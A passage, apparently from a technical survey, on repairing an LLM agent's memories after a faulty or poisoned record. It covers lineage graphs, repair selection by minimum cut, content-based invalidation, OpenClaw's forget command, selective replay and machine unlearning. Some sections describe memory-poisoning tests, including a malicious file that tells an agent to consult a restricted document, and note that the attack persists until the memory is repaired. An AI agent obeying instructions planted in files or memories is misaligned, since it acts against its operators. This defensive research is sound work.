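Repairing every item may cost more than it is worth, so the software also chooses which repairs to run. Each candidate *i* has a value *w* and a cost *c*, and may need the repaired versions of other memories as input. The software chooses *x* = 1 (repair) or *x* = 0 (leave withdrawn) for each candidate so as to

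maximise Σ (*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ, with *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ⱼ whenever *i* needs the repaired version of *j*.

The number λ sets how heavily costs count against value. The condition means the software can't repair s2, which the writer produced with s1 in view, unless it also repairs s1. Candidates that can't run get *x* = 0.

With invented values and λ = 0.5, the four descendants of r4 might look like this.

| Memory | Needs | Value *w* | Cost *c* | Score *w* − 0.5*c* |
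|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | nothing | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| s2 | s1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| f1 | s1 and s2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| n1 | f1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The condition allows only five selections. Repairing nothing scores 0, s1 alone scores −1, s1 and s2 score 2, adding f1 lowers the total to 0, and repairing all four scores 1. The best choice is to repair s1 and s2 and leave f1 and n1 withdrawn. Repairing s1 lowers the score by 1, but s2 depends on it and adds 3. Repairing the note n1 would add 1, but it depends on f1, which lowers the score by 2.

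A real store allows too many selections to list, so Zhao and colleagues convert the choice into a network of pipes between a source and a sink. A pipe runs from the source to each memory with a positive score, and from each memory with a negative score to the sink. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of the memory's score. A pipe too large to cut runs from each memory to every memory it depends on. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum cut, the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the source from the sink.

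In the example, pipes run from the source to s2 (capacity 3) and n1 (capacity 1), and from s1 (capacity 1) and f1 (capacity 2) to the sink. The minimum cut removes the pipes from the source to n1 and from s1 to the sink, for a total of 2. This means giving up n1's value and accepting s1's negative score. The source still connects to s2 and, through it, to s1, so these are the memories to repair. The positive scores add up to 4, and subtracting the cut leaves 2, the best total in the list above.

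This method finds the best selection for a given λ. If the operator sets a fixed budget instead, the problem becomes a version of the knapsack problem, for which no fast exact method is known in general.

### What MemoRepair withdrew and restored

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair and six existing memory systems, including Mem0, on ToolBench and MemoryArena. ToolBench contains recorded tool use with cached outputs and procedures, and MemoryArena contains long records of preferences and past events. After a deletion, correction or migration, the six existing systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items in service, and 92.4% to 99.7% of later actions used invalidated information, while both figures were 0% with MemoRepair.

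The zero follows from the design, because if the lineage is complete, the list of descendants contains every affected item and the barrier blocks everything on the list. Zhao and colleagues say that any method that withdraws the whole cascade guarantees this result, and removing all affected items also scored 0%. The figures for the other systems are more informative because they show that the usual ways of updating a memory hardly reach its descendants.

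The experiments also measured the share of repairable descendants that the software returned to service in a new, validated version. The next table gives the results, with figures in brackets for a policy that attempted every possible repair.

| Event | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% (24.6%) | 5.1% (5.5%) |
| Correction | 45.1% (48.8%) | 33.1% (35.6%) |
| Migration | 36.5% (38.7%) | 17.0% (18.4%) |

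These percentages exclude descendants whose mode was "remove", so the share of all descendants restored may be even lower. The repairs MemoRepair selected had 57% to 76% of the cost of attempting every repair. A simpler selector that favoured the best value per unit of cost restored less in every case, for example 20.3% after deletions on ToolBench. But even attempting every repair restored few items after deletions. On MemoryArena, most records and final answers needed the deleted item as an input, so the software could not rebuild them.

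The refund rule needs a correction, because the operator can supply the right text for r4. Even then, more than half of the repairable descendants stayed out of service.

The paper's task score comes from a formula and doesn't measure how much this loss hurts an agent. The formula deducts a full point for each affected item that a task used and that has no validated replacement, and half a point for each outdated item still visible, then divides by the number of affected items. It therefore scores leaving an outdated item in place as worse than removing it, an assumption the experiment doesn't test.

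Repaired items also need thorough checks. When the software checked only the format of replacements, 88.6% of the bad ones passed. When it ran only task tests, 29.8% passed. None of the bad ones passed the full set of checks, though Zhao and colleagues note that an item can pass them all and still be wrong in some later situation.

### What happens when lineage is incomplete

Zhao and colleagues repeated the purge after removing a small share of influence arrows at random.

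| Arrows missing | Affected items still in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

With 5% of the arrows missing, MemoRepair left almost as much in service as the best of the six ordinary systems, which left 69.8%.

A missing arrow does so much damage because the purge also loses everything beyond it. Suppose an item connects to the root by a single chain of *k* arrows, and each arrow is missing with probability *d*. The purge misses the item with probability

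1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

For *k* = 19, this gives 9.1%, 17.4%, 31.9% and 62.3% for the four rows of the table, close to the measured values. The affected items behaved roughly as if each were 19 steps from the root, although real graphs branch and 19 isn't a measured distance.

The refund example is less vulnerable to lost arrows because it is small and has a second route to f1. Losing the arrow from s1 to f1 would change nothing, because the purge would still reach f1 through s2. Losing the arrow from r4 to s1, however, would still leave all four derived memories in use. An agent that has built on its own notes for months may have much longer chains. If some of its notes came from shell commands or from people typing into a dashboard, a loss of 1% may be an underestimate.

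### Judging validity from content

A model can also compare memories with new evidence and judge which ones are no longer true. This could find entries with no recorded lineage, such as a customer's message that quotes the old help page.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, combine such a judgement with a dependency graph. When new evidence arrives, a language model classifies its relation to each of up to six stored memories as, for example, a duplicate, an update or a contradiction. If the evidence replaces a memory, the software marks that memory as superseded and follows the graph's arrows to the memories that depend on it. Those it directly supports become "needs verification", and decisions based on those become "historical only". In the paper's example, an agent learns that a hotel is sold out, so it marks the record that rooms are available as superseded and downgrades the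 claim and the booking decision that relied on it. The model judges only which memory the evidence replaces, and the benchmark supplies the dependency arrows.

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best of the other methods made 29. The difference came entirely from questions that assumed an outdated fact. On these, PACMI relied mostly on a separate check that warned the answering model about such assumptions, and without it made 50 errors on the 100 questions of this type. Without the step that follows the arrows, total errors rose from 3 to 11, but the increase wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six older memories, and the prompt held five entries, so the model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. Wang and colleagues also couldn't test for over-deletion because their cases contained no dependent memory that should have stayed valid.

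PACMI uses its labels to raise or lower an item's rank in searches, but it doesn't block any of these memories. An item marked "needs verification" still ranks slightly above one with no adjustment. So if r4 were superseded, the summary s1 could still reach the agent.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on content. One agent leaves a team of five, the other four change the shared plans, and the agent that left returns with its old memory. TRACE first applies explicit signals, such as a record that one item replaced another. A model then scans the events the agent missed for any that might undermine a stored item, and a second check determines whether each one does. If the team changes its destination, for example, an old train recommendation becomes useless even though no later message mentions the train.

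In a test in which group discussion had spread wrong conclusions, TRACE rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of invalid items and kept 92.6% to 98.3% of valid ones. Its rejection rate was lower on a benchmark in which later events undermine a memory without mentioning it, at 87.7% with Gemini, 50.5% with Qwen and 49.9% with DeepSeek. This benchmark counts a rejection only if the agent works out the current state and is not misled by a question that assumes the old one. In a subset run with Qwen, overall accuracy fell from 73.3% for short absences to 43.3% for long ones.

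On that subset, a competing method that reconciles memories as it writes them was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

These tests and Zhao and colleagues' used different material, so their error rates aren't directly comparable, but the types of error differ.

| | Following the lineage graph | Judging by content |
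|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Complete lineage | Evidence that conflicts with the memory, and a capable model |
| What it leaves in use | Everything beyond a missing arrow, and independent copies of the fault | Memories whose wording doesn't reveal the conflict |
| What it withdraws needlessly | Descendants that never took up the fault | Sound memories that the model misjudges |
| Invalid items missed in tests | 0% with complete lineage, 17.7% with 1% of arrows missing | 0.5% to 1.6% in TRACE's easier test, 12% to 50% in its harder one |

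A content check, like a text search, would probably miss note n1. Both content methods also need new evidence to start. If a faulty release drops the words "under 50 dollars" from a rule, no check runs until somebody notices the error and states the correct rule.

An operator can combine both approaches by blocking the descendants in the graph and then using a model to look for further copies among the remaining entries. Letting the same model release descendants from the block would be risky. In TRACE's harder test, two of the three models failed on about half of the invalid items, and such an error would put a faulty memory back in use.

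### OpenClaw's "memory forget"

OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, has a purge command based on recorded lineage. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which its developers accepted in August 2026, gives employee departures and legal erasure requests as the main reasons for the command. OpenClaw's "dreaming" feature, which condenses old sessions into lasting memories, merges entries from many sessions. Before this design, nobody could reliably trace a merged entry back to its sources.

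Each tracked entry now lists the sessions it came from, which OpenClaw calls its origins. When dreaming merges entries, ordinary code gives the merged entry all of their origins. The language model that writes the merged text never handles this list, so it can't drop or invent an origin.

The command `memory forget` selects sessions by identifier, by participant or by outside source, such as Gmail. It deletes every entry derived from at least one selected session, even if the entry also draws on sound sessions. The developers ruled out having a model remove one source from a merged text, which avoids the problem with editing s1 by hand. Its report lists these mixed entries so that the operator can rerun dreaming to rebuild what the sound sessions support. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the documentation for the command, warns that the program may not rebuild them automatically.

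OpenClaw's combined list has the weakness described earlier. If two sessions independently led to the same claim, OpenClaw stores both as origins of one entry, and forgetting either session deletes the entry.

Deletion alone wouldn't last, because OpenClaw reads old transcripts to find material for new memories. A purge also has to clear the record of which passages have been processed, so the next run would treat the purged sessions as new. OpenClaw therefore marks each purged session as forgotten, and automatic ingestion, imports of old sessions and forced re-indexing all skip it. The indexer checks for this mark again just before saving its results, so a job that began before the purge can't restore the content.

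The block applies to past sessions, not their content. If the same person repeats the false claim in a new conversation, OpenClaw can store it again unless the operator also adds a rule that excludes the source. For the refund rule, the operator would also have to correct the help page, or the agent may read the old text again.

The block is appropriate when the source record is bad, but not when the memory writer was faulty. Suppose a faulty release of the writer produced bad entries from ten sound sessions. The operator wants to delete those entries and process the sessions again with a working release. `memory forget` would delete the entries but also bar the sessions from being processed again, and repeating the command doesn't lift the block. The operator needs a way to select entries by the version that wrote them and delete them without blocking their source sessions.

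The OpenClaw documentation also lists what the command does not remove. The original transcripts stay in place, as do older entries with no recorded origins. If an agent edited a memory file directly, the command reports the file for a person to review. It removes lines that quote a purged passage exactly, but leaves untracked paraphrases, exports and outside backups. The operator has to repeat the purge for each agent. A preview that finds nothing means only that the selected sessions have no more matching items.

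Paraphrases are the most serious gap in removing faulty content. If the agent retrieved the refund rule in a later session and explained it to a customer in new words, any memory made from that session would have the later session as its origin. The documentation describes no link from the later session back to the memories the agent read during it. Under Ameur and colleagues' sound rule, that link would exist.

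### Over-deletion or doubtful memories

Withdrawing every descendant removes many sound memories when each memory is derived from many sources, but leaving doubtful memories in use risks further harm. The better choice depends on how likely a memory is to contain the fault, and on how harmful it would be to lose a sound memory or keep a faulty one.

Let *q* be the probability that a descendant contains the fault, *H* the expected harm if the agent keeps using a faulty memory, and *V* the value lost by withdrawing a sound one. Withdrawing it is better when

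*qH* > (1 − *q*)*V*, or *q* > *V*/(*V* + *H*).

If a summary saves the agent work worth 1 dollar, and a wrong refund rule would cost 50 dollars on average, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Chen and colleagues found that summaries kept a random token about a fifth of the time, and a rule that can be paraphrased probably survives more often, so the chance that a summary written directly from r4 contains the rule is well above the threshold. If the fault were a wrong nickname in a greeting, *H* might be as small as *V*, and the threshold would then be 50%.

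The loss *V* is smaller when the withdrawal is temporary. An operator who blocks memories without deleting them can read each one and release those that are sound. Keeping the text also preserves the history, which a company will need if it has to work out which customers received wrong refunds. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a method that rewrote outdated memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which kept the old text, answered all of them correctly.

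Labelling a doubtful memory protects less than blocking it. In Kwon's experiments, the word "probably" prevented all wrongly granted requests in only two of the five models. A label may be enough for memories that affect only the tone or content of an answer, but not for those that can lead the agent to pay out money.

Some evidence suggests that deleting too much does little harm. In the test with misleading group discussions, Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with giving the returning agent an empty memory. With Qwen, agents answered 96.4% of questions correctly with an empty memory and 94.3% with TRACE. But they could evidently answer most of those questions without any memory, unlike a support agent that relies on its memory for the company's refund policy.

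Over-deletion is likely to do the most harm on the subject of the fault itself, because the purge removes the most there. The operator can reduce this harm by adding the correct refund rule in the same step that blocks the old texts. The agent can then answer questions about approvals immediately, even if rewriting the summaries takes another hour.

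## Recomputing memories from clean sources

Blocking r4 and its descendants stops the agent from using the false refund rule, but the agent also loses its summaries of nine sound records. Recomputation restores them by rerunning the memory writer on sources that exclude the fault, so nobody has to find the fault inside a blended text. When Ameur and colleagues re-summarised the affected sessions after a purge, their agent's answers recovered to about the earlier level.

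### What a rebuild needs

Software can recompute a memory only if the store still holds the raw records behind it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a raw layer that is never edited. Software derives items from this layer and labels each one with its sources and the version of the extraction step. If the derived items are wrong, the software can build a new set from the raw layer. A system that replaces its records with summaries can't do this. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking the summaries that agents write of their own context, calls that replacement irreversible because every later step depends on the summary.

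The operator also needs a trustworthy writer and the lineage graph, which determines the order of the work because a memory can be rewritten only after all its parents are clean. For the refund rule, the order is as follows.

1. Replace r4 with the corrected help-page text, which requires a manager's approval for large refunds.
2. Write s1 from r1, r2, r3, the corrected r4 and r5.
3. Write s2 from r6 to r10, with the new s1 in view.
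4. Write f1 from the new s1 and s2.
5. Write n1 from the new f1.

This takes four model calls, and the corrected r4 and the four new texts each need a new embedding. If the operator rewrote s2 first, the writer would have the old s1 in its context and could copy the fault into the new s2. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues put a repaired memory back into use only after restoring the repaired memories it depends on. If the pipeline searches the store to choose what the writer sees, each new text needs its embedding before the next call, or the search won't find it.

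The rebuilt set of memories may be smaller than the original. Without the false rule, the writer has little reason to conclude in f1 that large claims are best settled at once. If the new reflection is about something else, n1 has no basis and the operator can drop it. The operator can also leave out memories that aren't worth rebuilding, as MemoRepair does.

Rerunning a call is harder when the pipeline chose the context by searching. If the software reuses the saved prompt and only swaps r4, it keeps the other entries that the original search found, some of which may also need repair. If it searches again, it may find memories that didn't exist when the original call ran. The software can avoid both problems by searching the repaired store and accepting only entries older than the original call.

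### Rolling summaries and checkpoints

Many agents keep one summary and update it as they go. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes this as

S_t = C(S_{t−1}, Δ_t),

where S_{t−1} is the previous summary, Δ_t is the history since then and C is the model that combines them. Each summary is a parent of the next, so every summary written after a fault enters is a descendant of the fault. The chain grows quickly. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns have passed through at least three rounds of summarising.

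Suppose a support agent updates its summary once a week for a year, and a false record enters in week 50. If the software kept only the latest summary, it has to start again from week 1 and make 52 calls. If it kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the state at a known point) from week 49, it can start there and make three. For a fault in week 5, the checkpoint from week 4 saves only four of the 52 calls, because every summary from week 5 onward has to be recomputed.

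A pipeline can limit that work by starting a fresh summary every 13 weeks. A fault in week 5 would then affect nine summaries instead of 48, provided the writer never sees the summaries from earlier quarters.

If the agent uses only the latest summary, the operator can also skip the chain of earlier summaries and summarise the remaining raw records in one or two rounds. This may give a better summary, because repeated summarising loses information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave a model 20 project constraints, such as a specific programming language version, and simulated long sessions in which the model summarised its own summaries. On average, 91% of the constraints survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. A rebuild that starts from an old summary inherits these losses, even if that summary doesn't contain the fault.

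### Rebuilding after a faulty release

If a faulty release of the memory writer caused the damage, the raw records need no correction. In the earlier example, where the faulty release dropped the 50-dollar condition from s2 and f1, a sound release regenerates s2 from r6–r10 and s1, then regenerates f1 and n1 in that order.

Before running the sound release on thousands of records, the operator can test it on a few with known answers, including rules with conditions such as "under 50 dollars". This is simpler than comparing its output with that of an earlier release. In Xu and colleagues' tests of eight switches between writers, that comparison predicted which memories would stay correct no better than the new writer's own accuracy did.

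The records also have to be free of the old release's output. If the store keeps the agent's replies along with the customers' messages, some replies will repeat the rule without its condition. Rebuilding memories from those replies would bring the error back.

### Behaving as if the agent had never seen the item

A rebuild needs a standard for when it is finished. Yao, Wei and colleagues (*Forgetting Without Restarting*, 2026) propose that after a request to forget an item, the agent should behave like an otherwise identical agent that never observed it. They study a running session, where the item may have reached the transcript, summaries, stored memories, pending plans and the cache. The cache stores the model's computations for the text in its context so that the server needn't repeat them for every reply.

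They describe a session as a series of steps. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*_t, such as a user message or a tool result, and its state changes from *R*_{t−1} to

*R*_t = F(*R*_{t−1}, *o*_t),

where F stands for the model and the software around it. The session has *T* steps, and the unwanted item first enters at step τ. The twin receives the same observations, except that the item is missing from *o*_τ. Forgetting is exact if the agent's state after the repair equals the twin's state at step *T*.

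Before step τ, both agents have identical states because they start in the same state and receive the same observations. Yao and colleagues call this the shared prefix. A repair can reuse it by cutting the cache back to the point just before the item arrived.

From step τ onwards, every step reads a state that may contain the item's influence. To keep any later state, someone would have to prove that the model ignored the affected part, which is usually impossible. The software therefore removes the item, goes back to the state at step τ − 1 and reruns the rest in order, which takes

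*T* − τ + 1 steps.

Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an exact method that can only read saved states or run the agent forward must compute each of the twin's states after step τ in turn, because none of the states saved after that step belongs to the twin.

| Item enters a 100-step session at | Steps to replay | Steps in a full reset | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 10 | 91 | 100 | 1.1 times fewer |
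| τ = 90 | 11 | 100 | 9.1 times fewer |

The same argument applies to a wrong rule if the replay replaces it with the correct one, since the prefix is still shared and the later steps still have to run again. In a long-term memory, the count can be lower than *T* − τ + 1. The bound assumes that each step reads the whole state, but a memory writer usually reads only a few entries, so memories outside the closure of r4 can stay even if they were written later.

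### Testing selective replay

Yao and colleagues built 280 test sessions from three benchmarks, LongMemEval, ToolSandbox (which tests tool use) and AgentDojo (which tests agents against instructions hidden in tool results). In each session, the agent received a private fact or an identifier and used it in an answer, and in some cases in a summary or a plan. Twelve more turns followed, half of them unrelated to the item. They then copied the state and tried a different way of forgetting on each copy, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model.

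The table shows how often the item appeared in the agent's final answer, its tool calls or the memories it wrote. Action difference measures how much the agent's tool use differed from the twin's, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Action difference | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
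| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the source only | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and its descendants | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Redact the exact text everywhere and rebuild | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.39 | 220 |
| Full reset without the item | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 133 |

Deleting the memory record had no effect. Telling the agent to forget looked effective on AgentDojo only because the test question didn't ask for the item. When the researchers tried six different questions, including "what were you told to forget?", at least one question recovered the item in every session.

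Removing the source and its descendants is the same as blocking a closure without rebuilding it. This removal stopped every leak, but the agent's actions still differed from the twin's because the agent had lost material that the twin would have had.

These leaks were all found by matching text, so Yao and colleagues also tested whether a forgotten item could influence an agent that never mentioned it. The agent learned that the user didn't want one of two similar providers, the user withdrew that preference, and the agent then had to choose between the two. As a baseline, an agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider in 32% of cases. Removing the source but keeping the derived texts resulted in a rate of 80%. Deleting the record, telling the agent to forget and redacting the exact text each left the rate at 100%. Selective replay resulted in 32%, the same as the baseline.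 The agents never stated the withdrawn preference in any of these tests.

This result is the most relevant to faulty content, because a wrong refund rule does its damage through the agent's decisions. Also redacting the avoided provider's name everywhere, including in the summaries, brought the rate down to 35%. That works for a name but not for a reworded refund rule.

Selective replay recomputed 9.3 times fewer tokens than a full reset, but ordinary caching accounts for much of the saving. A full reset that reuses the cache up to the point where the item entered needs 202 tokens, compared with 133 for selective replay. The remaining 1.5-fold advantage comes from knowing which later turns were unrelated to the item, so the software can copy their text instead of generating it again. The test program labeled those turns, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need better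 attribution than their proof assumes. When every later turn depended on the item, the advantage disappeared.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that a support agent may not meet.

- **Tool results must be reproducible.** The replay needs a saved copy of the environment, so that a lookup returns what it would have returned at the time.
- **User messages stay fixed.** Suppose the agent told a customer that an 800-dollar refund was on its way and the customer replied "Great, thanks". In the replay, the agent says that a manager has to approve the refund, but the customer's reply is still "Great, thanks".
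- **The model's output must be repeatable.** With the same random seeds, selective replay matched the twin word for word in all 450 draws. With different seeds, the researchers found no detectable difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.
- **Real actions can't be undone.** The proof assumes that the agent made no permanent changes outside the session after step τ.

The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fairly short sessions. The items were private facts, identifiers and a preference, not false rules.

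### Replaying only part of the history

*Selective Revocation and Replay*, an undated preprint by Uyar, applies a similar idea to memories that last across sessions. When an operator names a suspicious root, the software withdraws its recorded descendants and reruns only the write operations they affected, using cleaned inputs. If it can't clean a write's inputs, it restores a checkpoint from before the fault and reruns everything that followed.

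The main test had eight task sequences in which an agent reads a malicious file and later receives ordinary questions. Uyar used a deterministic program in place of a language model to make the runs repeatable. In the cases with explicit attacks, deleting the root, clearing the memory or withdrawing descendants without replay stopped the attack, but the agent could no longer answer later questions from what it had learned. Restoring a checkpoint and selective replay both stopped the attack and left 75% of those answers correct.

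With a memory of separate entries, selective replay took 9 model calls after the attack was discovered, compared with 17 for restoring a checkpoint. Doing nothing took 8 calls, apparently for the follow-up questions, so the repair itself may have taken one call with selective replay and nine with a checkpoint. With rolling summaries, the software always had to restore a checkpoint, which took 17 calls. This fits the problem described earlier, that almost everything after the fault depends on it.

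In a small test with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, the attack still worked in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six with selective replay. In one case, a file contained an instruction to look up reimbursement questions in a restricted document. The repair withdrew four memories and reran two writes. The agent then used the public policy again and still remembered a sound fact about contractors. Uyar ran this test only on separate entries, because runs with rolling summaries were less stable. The operator also has to identify the roots. The agent in the test could only search and read local files.

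A replay can skip steps that it should rerun. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support where a known faulty memory, such as a poisoned, outdated or badly summarised one, had led to a wrong answer. Their method deletes the faulty memory, follows the recorded dependencies, and reruns only the affected steps that could have influenced the answer. They then asked the last question again using the repaired memory store to see whether the error came back. The fourth column of the table below combines the second and third.

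| Method | Answer corrected | Wrong again when asked later | Corrected and stayed correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only steps relevant to the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% of those | 63% | 5.7 |
| Replay every step | 84.0% | 7.1% of those | 78% | 24.0 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% of those | 68% | 9.8 |

An operator who wants the fault gone for good would prefer to replay everything, though this takes four times as many calls. The method with the fewest calls looks best when judged by the corrected answer alone. Outdated memories had the worst results, with 78.1% of the corrected answers wrong again on the second attempt.

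The method also keeps a derived memory if it can trace that memory to at least one sound source, so s1 would stay in use because it draws on r1. In the tests, 141 of 143 derived memories passed this check, so the cleanup mostly deleted the known faults. Removing the check barely changed how often errors returned, which suggests the skipped steps mattered more. Wang and colleagues used planted faults and ran each configuration once, so the ranking is more informative than the exact rates.

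### Why a rebuild is not like compiling software

When a programmer corrects a source file, a build tool recompiles the files that depend on it. The tool follows exact rules, so the same input should give the same result, and some tools stop early if a recompiled file is identical to the old one. But a language model can word s1 differently each time, even when its meaning hasn't changed, so comparing the old and new text isn't enough to determine whether s2 needs rewriting too.

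Settings meant to remove randomness don't always make outputs reproducible. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) tested memory repair on hospital records with two 7-billion-parameter models. The models always chose the most likely next word, but their outputs still weren't exactly reproducible. When Chu built the memories twice from the same 13 patients' records, the number of patients for whom the agent used a corrected value changed by one or two, which was as large as the difference between repair methods.

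A rebuilt memory can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues separate noticing a change from repairing it in MemShift, their benchmark of memories derived from a person's e-mails, calendar and other records. Let *m* be the share of changed items that the memory failed to notice, *r* the share of rebuilt items that are right, and *a* the share of unnoticed items that are right anyway. The share of changed items that end up right is

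(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*.

Some benchmark items, such as the list of important contacts, depend on the person's own definitions. After the person changed these definitions, a memory that never detected the change (*m* = 1) gave the right value for 7.5% of the changed items. A memory that detected almost every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to recompute the value was right for 6.7%. Detecting the changes did not improve accuracy because the recomputed values were so often wrong.

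When four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters served as the writer, none rebuilt more than 25% of these items correctly, while a program that calculated them exactly got at least 91% right. Giving the model more records helped only if it was capable enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50.0% of the items right with a selection of records and 91.8% with all of them, which took up to 44,357 tokens per item. Qwen3.5-9B reached only 7.1% with every record. Having it write a program to do the calculation raised its share of correct values by 57 percentage points after records changed, but after records were deleted, its programs often returned values that should no longer have existed.

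Most memories don't need this kind of calculation. For plain facts, such as a contact's employer, Qwen3.5-9B rebuilt 89.1% correctly after records changed, close to the 90.7% for exact recomputation. A support agent's summary of a few refund cases is more like these facts. A memory such as "the average large refund takes six days" is more like the definitions, so the operator should have a program recalculate it.

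Current memory systems also often fail to update a memory when something it depends on changes. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,692 events about travel, shopping and university courses, in which the answers follow from several records by fixed rules. In a simplified example, an employee has three business trips abroad. Her hotel booking for one trip is then cancelled and replaced with one in her home country. The number of foreign trips falls to two, although the new record doesn't mention that number.

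The researchers tracked 132 questions as the history grew and tested four memory systems, including Mem0. When the previous answer was right, the systems gave the right new answer after 82.4% of changes that a new record stated outright and 41.1% of changes that only followed from other records, as with the foreign trips. They kept 91% to 93% of the answers that should have stayed the same. The 82.4% figure is less certain than the 41.1% figure because only 18 of the 106 changes were stated outright.

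Although these were ordinary changes, not corrections of faults, they suggest that adding the right refund rule to a store won't reliably correct the memories built on the wrong one. Gao and colleagues conclude that a memory system has to record what each stored conclusion depends on and recompute that conclusion when an input changes.

### Reading the sources instead of rebuilding

An agent can also do without some of its derived memories. On MemDerive, a simple keyword search over the original records led to correct answers for 58.3% of questions, compared with 30.4% to 48.3% for the memory systems. Keyword search cost more, at $73.55 in total, because it gave the answering model more text. The memory systems cost $9.13 to $37.67 to answer the same questions, plus up to $2.57 to build the memories.

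Chu compared the two approaches after a record had changed. He or she doubled the strength of one prescribed drug in each of 13 patients' files and asked for a medication list. Models that read the current records listed the new strength for all 13 patients, while models with rebuilt memories did so for eight or nine. In every miss, the rebuilt memory contained the new strength but the model left it out of its answer, and most of those models had omitted the same drug before the change. With outdated memories left in place, the models listed the old strength for eight patients. The models that read the records sometimes omitted other drugs, and the overall success rates didn't differ significantly.

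Rebuilding only the affected memories took 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding them all. But on these short records, writing, repairing and using the memories still took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as reading the records each time. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens with material that the question didn't need, memory took fewer total tokens than rereading after 2 to 14 uses. Part of that saving came from extractions that stopped early and lost content. Reading only the relevant documents took the fewest tokens throughout.

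For the refund policy, the simplest repair may therefore be to correct the help page and have the agent read it before deciding on a refund. The operator can then rebuild only the memories that combine many sessions, such as a customer's history, because those sessions would be too long to read each time.

### When recomputation fails

**The fault is in another record.** If the operator missed a second root, such as a message in r7 that quotes the old help page, a writer that reads r6 to r10 may put the false rule back into s2. The writer would also have the corrected r4 in its context through s1, and would have to choose between the two versions. The agent's saved replies carry the same risk, as they do after a faulty release. The operator should search the sources for copies of the false rule before rebuilding, and afterwards check the new texts for it in any wording.

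**The raw records may be gone.** Some systems never keep them, and others delete them after a set period. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that raw records may contain passwords, personal information and conclusions later shown to be false, so keeping them forever is also risky. If only r2 and r5 remain, the writer can produce a partial s1 that covers those two cases. Asking a model to clean the old s1 instead is difficult because the fault is blended into the summary. It is safer to accept a gap and tell the agent that its record of that period is incomplete.

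A company that deletes raw records after 90 days could keep a short extract of each one, written from that record alone. The extracts would lose detail, but an operator could drop the extract of r4 and rebuild s1 from the others. For personal data, this may defeat the purpose of deletion, since each extract is another copy.

If the agent has already issued a refund, a replay that runs the refund tool again could pay the customer twice. Yao and colleagues simulate such calls during the replay and use each call's identifier to prevent a second real one. Wang and colleagues require tools that can be reset or that offer a compensating action, such as reclaiming a payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, lists replaying from safe checkpoints and undoing state changes as open problems.

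The counterfactual standard also gives the wrong result for faulty content here. An agent that had never seen the false rule would not remember paying 900 dollars without approval, but the payment did happen. If the rebuilt memory leaves it out, the agent may approve the same refund again when the customer writes back. The operator should therefore keep a raw record of the payment, taken from the payment system rather than the agent's notes, and include it among the sources for the rebuild. The new summary can then state that the company paid the refund without a manager's approval.

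## How far the comparison with machine unlearning holds

Replaying an agent's history without a faulty record resembles retraining a model without one of its training examples. Machine unlearning, which researchers have studied since 2015, aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model's parameters without full retraining. Some of its methods also apply to stored memories, but its hardest problems mostly don't arise unless the fault has also reached the model's weights.

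### From sums to shards

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), their method puts a layer of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm, so forgetting an item means updating a few sums. Suppose a program estimates how long refunds take from five cases of 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 days. It stores the sum, 30, and the count, 5, and estimates 6 days. If the 10-day case turns out to be an error, the program reduces the sum to 20 and the count to 4, and estimates 5 days. Starting over with the four correct cases would give the same result, but the program doesn't have to read them again.

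Cao and Yang's method works when the learning algorithm's queries to the data are fixed in advance. In a neural network, each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that the method therefore doesn't scale to such networks, and they propose SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

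SISA divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. To make a prediction, it combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. Each item is in only one shard, so removing its influence means retraining one model. With 20 equal shards, that retraining uses at most 5% of the data.

Several deletions usually fall in different shards. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 0.95, so after *k* deletions the expected number of shards to retrain is

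20 × (1 − 0.95^*k*).

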